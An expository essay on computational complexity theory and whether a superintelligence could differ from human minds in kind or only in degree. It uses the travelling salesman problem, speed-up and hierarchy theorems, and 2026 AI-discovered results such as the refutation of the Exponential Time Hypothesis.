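# Complexity classes and the difference between human-level and superhuman intelligence

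## The question and the concepts it needs

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem takes to solve, and how fast those requirements grow with the size of the problem. A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within a stated rate of growth. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. A mind that worked exactly like a person's, but a million times faster, could finish many problems that no person lives long enough to finish. The question is whether it could solve a different class of problems or just larger cases of the problems people already solve.

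Most of the difficulty is in defining "class" and "cannot", and the travelling salesman problem helps considerably with both. A salesman has a list of cities and the distance between every pair, and wants the shortest route that visits each city once and returns to the start.

### Methods, sizes and growth

A proof about every possible method for solving a problem requires a definition of "method". Alan Turing gave one in 1936 with an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol; a head that reads and writes one square at a time; and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table fixes the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Applying one rule counts as one step. A Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, but more slowly. Turing also described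 a universal machine, which reads another machine's rule table from its tape and imitates that machine. There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

A "problem" here means an infinite family of questions. The travelling salesman problem covers every possible list of cities, and one particular list of fifteen towns is an instance of it. The size of an instance, n, is strictly the length of its description, including the digits of the distances, but for this problem the number of cities is a good enough measure.

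The obvious method is to try every tour. With the starting city fixed, the other n − 1 cities can come in (n − 1)! orders, but this counts each round trip twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 tours to measure. In 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method that works up from small groups of cities. For each group and each city in it, the method records the length of the shortest route that leaves the start, visits the whole group and ends at that city. It computes each record from those for groups one city smaller. There are about n × 2ⁿ records and each takes about n comparisons, so the method takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps.

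| Cities (n) | Reading the table of distances: n² | Bellman–Held–Karp: n² × 2ⁿ | Trying every tour: (n − 1)!/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 102,400 | 181,440 |
| 20 | 400 | 420 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | 900 | 970 billion | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 60 | 3,600 | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10⁷⁹ |

Theorists compare such formulas in big-O notation. A running time is O(n²) if it stays below some fixed multiple of n² once n is large enough. The multiple can be any size, so the notation ignores constant factors. A mind that runs the same method a million times faster therefore has the same big-O running time as the slower one. The linear speed-up theorem is a formal counterpart to this point.

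The most important distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n or n², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares it to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The distinction is convenient because it does not shift when a Turing machine gets a second tape, and because a polynomial method that calls another polynomial method as a subroutine is still polynomial. Aaronson concedes that polynomial methods are not always practical, nor exponential ones always impractical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but fast at any size one is likely to meet. Some growth rates, such as n raised to the power log n, fall between the two. Theorists grew comfortable equating "polynomial" with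 "usable" and "exponential" with "unusable" because this has so often proved true in practice. That seems a fair defence of a convention, but it generalises from the problems people happen to have studied and guarantees nothing about any particular instance.

### P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It includes finding the shortest road route between two cities, because Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method takes about n² steps on a map of n cities.

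NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", as people often suppose.) The travelling salesman problem is in NP when the question is whether a tour of at most L kilometres exists, because anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its n distances. Finding such a tour may be far harder. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem in polynomial time needs no evidence.

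PSPACE limits memory to a fixed power of n but does not limit time. It contains all of NP. For example, a machine can try the salesman's tours one at a time, erasing each before writing the next, so the search takes very long but needs little memory. Now suppose two players share one van on a map of one-way roads and take turns choosing the next city. They may never return to a city, and a player with no legal move loses. Deciding whether the first player can force a win looks harder than any problem in NP. Nobody knows of short evidence for a "yes", because a winning strategy has to answer every move the opponent might make.

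EXPTIME allows time up to 2 raised to a fixed power of n. It contains PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and if it repeats one, it will loop forever. The standard example of an EXPTIME problem is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ and that this version of chess is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so no player, human or machine, can have a polynomial-time method for solving it.

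"Among the hardest" has an exact meaning, based on reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem's instances into another's that keeps the answer the same. For example, one problem asks whether a round trip along the roads on a map can visit each of n towns exactly once. This can be translated into the travelling salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a direct road joins them and 2 otherwise, then asking whether there is a tour of length at most n. A tour of n towns has n legs, so it can only be that short if every leg follows a road. A fast method for the travelling salesman problem therefore gives a fast method for the road map problem too.

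A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The yes-or-no version of the salesman's problem is NP-complete, and so is the question of whether Facebook has a large group of users who are all friends with one another. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the Facebook example to explain the subject in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He counts tens of thousands of equivalent problems, so a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all of them.

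Popular accounts, including Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, often call the search for the shortest tour NP-complete as well. Strictly, the search is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it. It may lie outside NP, because nobody knows a quick way to check that a tour is the shortest. The difference matters little, because a fast method for the yes-or-no question could also find the shortest length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths.

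Whether P equals NP is still open. Most computer scientists expect that the two differ. Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026, agrees and expects no proof within a lifetime, by people or machines. Scott Aaronson has become more hopeful. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs, and theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the main problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 25 November Aaronson wrote of feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

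Whether P equals NP matters less to a comparison of minds than one might think. *Computational Complexity* explains that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P might differ from NP while existing programs work well on the instances people care about.

The second possibility arises because these classes are defined by the worst case, the resources needed for the hardest instance of each size. Concorde, a well-known program for finding provably shortest tours, handles many large maps. It starts from a relaxed problem that permits several separate loops in place of one tour, then adds constraints that forbid such loops. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, built maps on which this approach performs poorly. For one family, where the distance from A to B may differ from the distance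 from B to A, they proved that the number of constraints needed grows at least in proportion to φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. They also constructed families of cities in the plane on which Concorde's solving time grows exponentially. They call these instances pathological, and such instances are unlikely to arise in practice.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His later book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces the definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of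 smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

In complexity theory, greater speed is only a constant-factor improvement. The same is true of collective work by a group of fixed size, since a million copies working in parallel save at most a factor of a million over one copy working alone. Only quality could plausibly make a difference that shows up in big-O notation, but the definition of quality relies on the word it is supposed to explain. Bostrom uses analogies instead. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, a quality superintelligence would be to people what people are to other animals, or what a person with a certain mental faculty is to someone without it. It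 could carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice.

The same chapter distinguishes direct from indirect reach. Each form's direct reach consists of the tasks it does best, which differ from form to form. Their indirect reach is the same, because any one of them could eventually build the others. Bostrom also reports that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and that signals between them travel about two million times faster. Fast parts do not by themselves make a fast mind, but they make a millionfold speed-up more plausible than it first sounds. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

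The threshold for superintelligence is partly a matter of choice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a high one. Its artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

### Three readings of "different in kind"

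A complexity class is a set of problems, so using classes to compare two minds requires treating each mind as a method for solving problems and imagining it applied to ever larger instances with unlimited paper. Real minds have limited paper and time. The claim that a superintelligence differs from people in kind, in the sense that it can do something they cannot, therefore means different things depending on whether "cannot" refers to these idealized minds or to real ones.

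It may mean *cannot at all*, so that one mind computes something the other never could, even with unlimited time and memory. A mind that could decide the halting problem would have this advantage over every Turing machine.

It may mean *cannot within polynomial resources*. Both minds would finish eventually, but on some problem the resources one needs grow polynomially with the problem's size, while those the other needs must grow faster. Quantum computers are the closest thing to a real example. The best method Aaronson cites for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, whereas a quantum computer could factor it in polynomial time. This difference is conjectured, since nobody has proved that ordinary computers lack a polynomial-time method.

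Or it may mean *cannot within feasible resources*. In this sense, one mind can solve a particular instance of a problem with the time, memory and energy it has, and the other cannot. The answer can change with those resources.

Two minds can differ on the feasible reading but not on the other two. Suppose both use the Bellman–Held–Karp method to find the shortest tour of thirty cities, which takes about 970 billion steps. A mind that performs a million steps per second finishes in eleven days, while one that performs a single step per second needs some 30,000 years, so only the fast mind can solve the problem within feasible resources. But the slow mind would find the same tour if it lived long enough and had paper for about thirty billion records, so it can solve the problem in principle. The method takes exponential time, O(n² × 2ⁿ), for both minds, and both can solve the same problems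 in polynomial time. Someone who uses either of the first two readings will call this a difference in degree, and someone who uses the feasible reading will call it a difference in kind, even if they agree on all the facts. At sixty cities, the fast mind could not feasibly finish either, because it would need about 130 million years.

Writers on superintelligence seldom specify which reading they intend. The reading-group summary of quality superintelligence includes the words "in practice", which points to feasible resources. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes the same idea as doing "what humans can't", with no qualification. It treats the difference as one of kind, holding that people have only a subset of the capabilities of an artificial general intelligence. The essay *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence* attributes the belief in a difference in kind to Bostrom and the AI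 researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and credits Hinton with suggesting that future systems will think thoughts humans could never conceive.

The essay itself takes the opposite view, that researchers are really describing the same cognitive architecture with better resources and faster execution. Aaronson's 2008 post *The Singularity Is Far* also argues that the difference is one of degree, because any sufficiently capable machine can simulate any other. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, based on a score that averages performance across all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They list the limits associated with P, NP and PSPACE among those that would also bind a superintelligence, but add that these are often worst-case limits, well above the computation needed for a good approximate solution in practice.

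## What the theorems say about faster machines and real problem sizes

### A fixed speed advantage

Complexity classes have to be defined so that even a millionfold speed-up makes no difference. The reason is the linear speed-up theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 in the paper that gave the field its name. If a Turing machine with several tapes solves a problem in T(n) steps, where T(n) grows faster than n, then for any constant factor, such as a hundred or a million, another Turing machine solves the same problem in T(n) divided by that factor, plus roughly n steps to read the input.

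The second machine is faster because each of its symbols holds more information. Suppose the first machine writes only 0s and 1s. The second machine divides the first one's tape into blocks of m squares and stores each block as a single symbol from a much larger alphabet. In m steps the first machine's head can move at most m squares, so it cannot get past the blocks next to the one where it started. The second machine takes four steps to read its current block and both neighbours. Its rule table lists what the first machine would do over the next m steps, so it needs only two more steps to write the result. Six steps of the second machine therefore replace m steps of the first. Blocks of 600 squares give a hundredfold speed-up, and blocks of six million squares give a millionfold one but require an alphabet of 2 to the power of six million symbols.

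Nobody could build that machine, but the proof shows that the number of steps depends on how much work the designer puts into each step. Only the rate at which that number grows can therefore be a property of the problem. A mind that runs a million times faster than a person's in effect takes larger steps, so its speed never changes the class of a problem.

### An advantage that grows with the problem

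The 1965 paper also contained the first time hierarchy theorem, which Fred Hennie and Stearns sharpened a year later. Suppose g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n). Then there is a problem that some machine solves in about g(n) steps and no machine solves in f(n) steps. For example, n³ steps are enough for some problems that n² steps are not. (The theorem requires that a machine can work out g(n) quickly enough to use it as a time limit, which holds for all the usual formulas.)

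The proof uses a machine D whose input is the rule table of another machine, M. D imitates M on M's own rule table, stops after g(n) steps and, if M has answered by then, gives the opposite answer. If M could solve D's problem within f(n) steps, D would have time to finish the imitation and contradict M, so M would be wrong about that input. The factor of log f(n) allows for the extra steps that imitation takes. Adding unused rules to M's table makes the input long enough that D can finish the imitation within g(n) steps.

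A speed advantage that grows with n can therefore matter in the theory. Suppose one mind has time for n² steps on an instance of size n, and another is n times faster, so that it is a thousand times faster at size one thousand. The second mind has time for n³ steps, and the theorem guarantees that it can solve some problems within its limit that the first cannot solve within its own. Even so, the two minds solve the same problems in polynomial time, because a power of n multiplied by n is still a power of n. The advantage would have to grow faster than every fixed power of n to turn an exponential task into a polynomial one.

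Such an advantage is hard to get. A group of minds could get it by doubling its membership each time the problem gained another yes-or-no choice, but at 300 choices it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ members, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An AI system whose speed doubles every year does not have it either, because on any given date it is faster than a person by the same factor on instances of every size. If it uses each year's doubling for exhaustive search, it can handle problems with one more choice each year.

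The proof uses an artificial problem designed to be hard. Theorists have used reductions to extend the conclusion to some natural problems, including chess on an n × n board, but nobody has done so for the travelling salesman problem.

### What a millionfold speed-up buys

In the thirty-city example, one mind performed one step per second and the other performed a million. The largest instance each can finish in a year depends on the method's running time.

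| Steps the method takes | Largest n at one step per second | Largest n at a million steps per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 31.6 million | 31.6 trillion | × 1,000,000 |
| n² | 5,617 | 5.6 million | × 1,000 |
| n³ | 316 | 31,600 | × 100 |
| 2ⁿ | 24 | 44 | + 20 |
| n² × 2ⁿ (Bellman–Held–Karp) | 16 | 34 | + 18 |
| (n − 1)!/2 (trying every tour) | 12 | 17 | + 5 |

If an algorithm takes n² steps, running a million times as many steps allows n to be 1,000 times larger, because 1,000 is the square root of a million. If it takes n³ steps, n can be 100 times larger, because 100 is the cube root of a million. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, n can increase by only about 20, because each increase of one doubles the work and a million is about 2²⁰.

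Reading takes linear time, so the fast mind gets through a million times as much text. Comparing every pair of documents in a collection takes about n² steps, so the fast mind can manage an archive of 5.6 million documents and the slow one a few thousand. The textbook method for multiplying two square tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, so the fast mind can handle tables a hundred times as wide. If the task is to search every combination of yes-or-no choices, the fast mind can handle 44 choices and the slow one 24. The fast mind would therefore seem vastly superior to an observer who saw only the reading, but its advantage in the search might hardly be noticeable.

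Speed still helps on exponential problems. At any fixed size, the mind that is a million times faster finishes in an hour what takes the other 114 years. The gain of 20 in problem size also depends on the base of the exponential. With a method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps, the same speed-up adds about 145.

A better method can help more than extra speed. With the Bellman–Held–Karp method, the slow mind solves sixteen cities in its year, while the fast mind solves seventeen by trying every tour. From eighteen cities upwards, the slow mind with the better method finishes first. This gives some support for treating Bostrom's quality superintelligence separately from speed superintelligence, if quality includes finding better methods. But methods are easy to pass on, and the slow mind could follow Bellman–Held–Karp without being able to invent it.

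### What a class leaves out

Constant factors are the most familiar thing that asymptotic bounds leave out. For example, a method that takes 1,000,000n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps whenever n is less than a million.

An algorithm that is slow in the worst case can be fast on typical inputs. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops from several warehouses. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed instances on which the standard version takes exponentially many steps. Businesses kept using it because the instances they met were nothing like those. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later gave a theoretical reason for its speed in practice. They showed that a version of the method takes only polynomial time on average after small random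 changes to the numbers in any instance.

The same gap appears in 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about variables that can each be true or false. An instance is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each mentioning at most three variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. Programs routinely solve instances from chip design with more than a million variables. Yet a random instance with a few hundred variables can be harder for them if it has about 4.26 conditions per variable, the ratio at which random instances switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

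Cryptographers need instances that are almost always hard, so they choose them at random and avoid the structure that makes practical problems easy. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) calls the resulting situation "Optiland", where AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits of P = NP while codes stay secure. If that is right, a worst-case theorem is poor evidence that a superintelligence would fail at a practical task. A superintelligence would also have less to add, since existing programs already do well on many such tasks.

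Classes defined by exact answers also don't describe how hard it is to find approximate ones. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed that polynomial-time methods can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour when the cities lie in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. Programs also find very good tours in practice. For a test instance of 1,904,711 towns and other populated places around the world, Keld Helsgaun's program found a tour of about 7.516 million kilometres.

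Nobody knows the shortest tour of these places, but a relaxed version of the problem limits how much shorter it could be than Helsgaun's tour. The relaxed version, of the kind that Concorde starts from, allows every real tour and other solutions too, so its best solution cannot be longer than the shortest tour. For the world instance, this lower bound is less than 0.05 per cent below the length of Helsgaun's tour. A superintelligence could therefore shorten that route of 7.5 million kilometres by at most about 3,600 kilometres. Finding the exact shortest tour is as hard as ever, but almost nothing of practical value depends on it.

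Approximation does not always help. The reduction from the road map problem gave two towns a distance of 2 if no road joined them. If that distance is raised to 1,000 × n, the shortest tour has length n when a round trip by road exists, and every tour is longer than 1,000 × n when none does. Any method guaranteed to come within a factor of a thousand of the shortest tour would therefore settle an NP-complete question. Real maps don't have such distances, because two towns can be no farther apart than the length of a detour through a third.

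A complexity class also places no limit on a finite set of questions, because someone could in principle write down all the answers in advance. Ordinary chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a finite table could hold the correct result for each. In big-O terms, ordinary chess therefore takes constant time, even though chess on an n × n board is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME. Existing databases cover a small part of this table, giving the result under perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces.

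Aaronson applies this point to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If the conversation has a maximum length, a table could list a plausible human reply for every possible conversation so far, and a machine using it could in principle pass. With thirty possible characters and a limit of a thousand, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ conversations, so the table is impossible to build. Aaronson concludes that any serious claim that machines cannot pass has to be about resources, specifically whether a program can pass if its size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the conversation. The same applies to any bounded list of tasks that supposedly only a superintelligence could do. A person with the right table could do them too, so "cannot" has to refer to the resources needed to get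 the answers.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems changed the known growth rate of 3-SAT, a famous problem, without making any instance easier to solve in practice. Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster algorithm, published by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer in 1985, whose running time grows as roughly 1.618ⁿ. Later researchers lowered the base further, but the time remained exponential.

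In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. Theorists used ETH to derive lower bounds for many other problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

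On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). OpenAI's model found its own algorithm the same day.

Both algorithms do more than ETH required. They count the assignments that satisfy an instance, and they work for conditions of any fixed length, not just three variables. OpenAI's also needs only polynomial memory, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both:

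2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Because √log n eventually outgrows log log n by any factor, the exponent eventually drops below εn for every positive ε, which contradicts ETH. But as a fraction of n, it shrinks very slowly. Suppose logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is 1, which is generous. At 65,536 variables the exponent is still exactly n, so the formula gives no saving over exhaustive search. The exponent does not fall to half of n until there are 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

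*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the formula for Anthropic's algorithm comes from. The algorithm turns the counting problem into one enormous sum over a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It replaces the checks that nodes agree on these strings with a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, then merges groups of nodes and repeats this on the merged network. Each extra level of repetition squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent for each shared bit by 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the bound. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that reduces an instance with many conditions to instances with fewer.

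Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Anthropic's formal proof covers its main theorem. OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which still refutes ETH. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but a reader still has to compare that theorem with the one in the paper. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found that the file correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound. Both formal proofs count the steps of a Turing machine, whereas the papers give running times for an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that on 6 November a volunteer, Carlos Toledo, announced checks that close this gap for both proofs.

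In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithms do anything new. The version that attains the announced bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search below 2 to the power of ten billion variables. Both versions therefore try every assignment on any input that fits in any computer's memory.

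Anthropic's algorithm is no more usable. Majdoddin compared it with the best existing methods and estimated that for general 3-SAT it becomes faster only at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Improvements lowered this threshold to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. For instances with one condition per variable, they lowered it from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better engineering will not make this design practical, because Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm with the same grid-like structure can beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

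Much of the theory built on ETH also survives in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a hypothesis that Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. In an equivalent form, the hypothesis is that no method solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^c)) time for any c below 1, which rules out even an exponent of n^0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this. For the shortest tour of n points in the plane, ETH had ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or any other power of n below one half.

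It is only partly clear how widely the faster growth rate applies. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proved that it extends to every multitape nondeterministic Turing machine, the idealized guessing machine behind the "N" in NP, whose guesses an ordinary machine can simulate in subexponential time. But that result measures growth against the guessing machine's running time, and translating one problem into another can eliminate the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example. The algorithms carry over to vertex cover, which asks for a small set of junctions that touches every road, but they do not evidently carry over when the chosen junctions must also form a connected network. Expressing that requirement in the natural way takes about n log n variables,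 and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the √log n saved.

The refutation has nearly the opposite effect of a millionfold speed-up. The speed-up makes larger instances solvable in practice, by a lot or a little depending on the problem, without changing the growth rate. The new algorithms improve the growth rate but don't extend what can be solved in practice. Ranking minds by the best growth rate they had found for 3-SAT would have put these two AI systems above every human in history, even though their algorithms solve no instance that a person could not already solve.

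### A limit that binds at 610 symbols

Some lower bounds do apply to problems short enough to write down. The best known is by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, and it first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, with a full account published by both in 2002. It concerns a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, such as "every finite set that has a member has a smallest member". A mechanical procedure can decide whether any sentence in this language is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, where each gate combines two signals into one. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe.

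There are more functions of m yes-or-no inputs than there are small circuits, so some functions need enormous circuits. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed how to describe one of these hard functions in a short sentence of the language that is true exactly when the function's value on a given input is yes. A circuit that decided all such sentences would compute the function, so it must be at least as large as the function requires.

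The bound covers every circuit for sentences of this length, including one that stores all the answers in a lookup table. It doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the bound is on the amount of hardware needed. A superintelligence that turned every atom within reach into circuitry could not build a circuit that was right about all of these sentences.

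The theorem is still a worst-case result. A program called MONA decides many useful sentences in this language, and engineers have used it to verify software and hardware. The theorem doesn't identify which sentences a given mind will get wrong, and a superintelligence might well decide far more of them than any person. It does show that a limit on what is feasible can hold for every physically possible mind, even for sentences shorter than many paragraphs. People are subject to the same limit, so it restricts what a superintelligence could do but doesn't distinguish superintelligence from human intelligence.

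### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open on 5 December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations and reports no solution to P versus NP.

The refutation of ETH did not settle whether P = NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. Popular AI gives the example of 2^√n, which is subexponential but outgrows every fixed power of n. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation, then rose to 96 per cent after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, attributes the more hopeful mood of the following day to a new OpenAI proof of a lower bound for matrix multiplication. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving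 P ≠ NP.

Kurt Gödel asked the version of the P versus NP question most relevant to comparing minds before the question had that name. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson quotes, he asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string of n binary symbols takes 2ⁿ attempts, and at n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. Gödel wrote that if some machine needed only about K × n or K × n² steps, for a constant K, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

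P = NP would not guarantee a fast way to find proofs. The number of steps needed to find a proof of n symbols could still grow as n¹⁰⁰, so a proof of 1,000 symbols could take up to 10³⁰⁰ steps. P ≠ NP would not make any particular theorem hard to prove, either. Mathematicians regularly find proofs far longer than 1,000 symbols, because the statements they work on have structure that a blind search would not use.

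## The argument from universal computation

A millionfold speed-up does not change growth rates. A different argument leads to the broader conclusion that no mind could understand anything that people are entirely unable to understand. This argument has three premises.

1. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other computer, given enough time and memory.
2. People are above that threshold.
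3. Anyone who can simulate a mind can understand whatever that mind understands.

If all three premises are true, no mind could surpass people in the way that people surpass dogs. The argument needs the third premise, though its proponents often leave it unstated. The first two alone imply only that a person could reproduce a superintelligence's answers, which a pocket calculator with enough memory and the right program could also do.

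### The threshold

Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in reply to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that people would merge with their machines by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines are compatible with the known laws of physics, but he rejected the idea that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He wrote that the same intuition would lead us to expect a model of computation that is as far beyond the Turing machine as the Turing machine is beyond the finite automaton, and that we know this expectation is wrong.

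A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with 100 states has to decide whether a row of opening brackets followed by a row of closing brackets balances. There are 101 possible numbers of opening brackets from 0 to 100, so two of them, say 40 and 70, must leave the machine in the same state. If 40 closing brackets follow, it gives the same answer in both cases, although only the first string balances. An automaton with more states can handle longer rows, but it still fails once the rows are long enough.

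A tape removes the problem, because the machine can keep a tally on it. No later addition has produced a comparable jump in what machines can compute. A second tape or a larger alphabet can make a machine faster, but an ordinary Turing machine can still follow the faster machine's rules one at a time and reach the same answers.

Theorists have proved this for each of the standard designs. The wider claim, that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, is one form of the Church–Turing thesis. It has no proof, but nobody has found a counterexample since 1936. The first premise therefore seems safe if "cannot" means "cannot at all". The thesis doesn't support the polynomial reading, because a simulation can be exponentially slower than the original. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer, for instance, but the known general methods take exponential time.

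Aaronson allows that someone who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be "a pretty impressive fellow", but he thinks we could still understand history shaped by such minds if we played it back in "extreme slow motion". At that ratio, a person would need 27 years to follow one day of the fast mind's thoughts, and 10,000 years to follow one year of them. Someone who cares about feasible resources could accept Aaronson's points and still call the difference one of kind.

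### Whether people are universal

Turing arrived at his machine by analysing what a clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper, so a clerk can do what the machine does. A person who never tires or makes mistakes, and who has unlimited paper and time, is a universal computer. Without the paper, the same person is a finite automaton, because a brain has only finitely many states. But a laptop is a finite automaton too, and so is any superintelligence made of a finite number of atoms, so this limit doesn't distinguish people from a superintelligence. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, answers the objection that brains are finite by saying that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is true until they run out of matter, and a superintelligence would eventually run out as well.

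Time is a more serious problem. A person who applied one rule per second, eight hours a day, for fifty years would complete about 530 million steps. One processor core running at a billion steps per second does that in about half a second. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each token. A person doing one of these per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

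Universality is also surprisingly common. A row of black and white cells can perform universal computation under a single rule that sets each cell's next colour using only its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram goes further, arguing that swirling patterns in nature carry out computations as sophisticated as those of our brains. If he is right, the second premise is true but gives people no special standing, since even an ant's nervous system might contain everything a universal computer needs.

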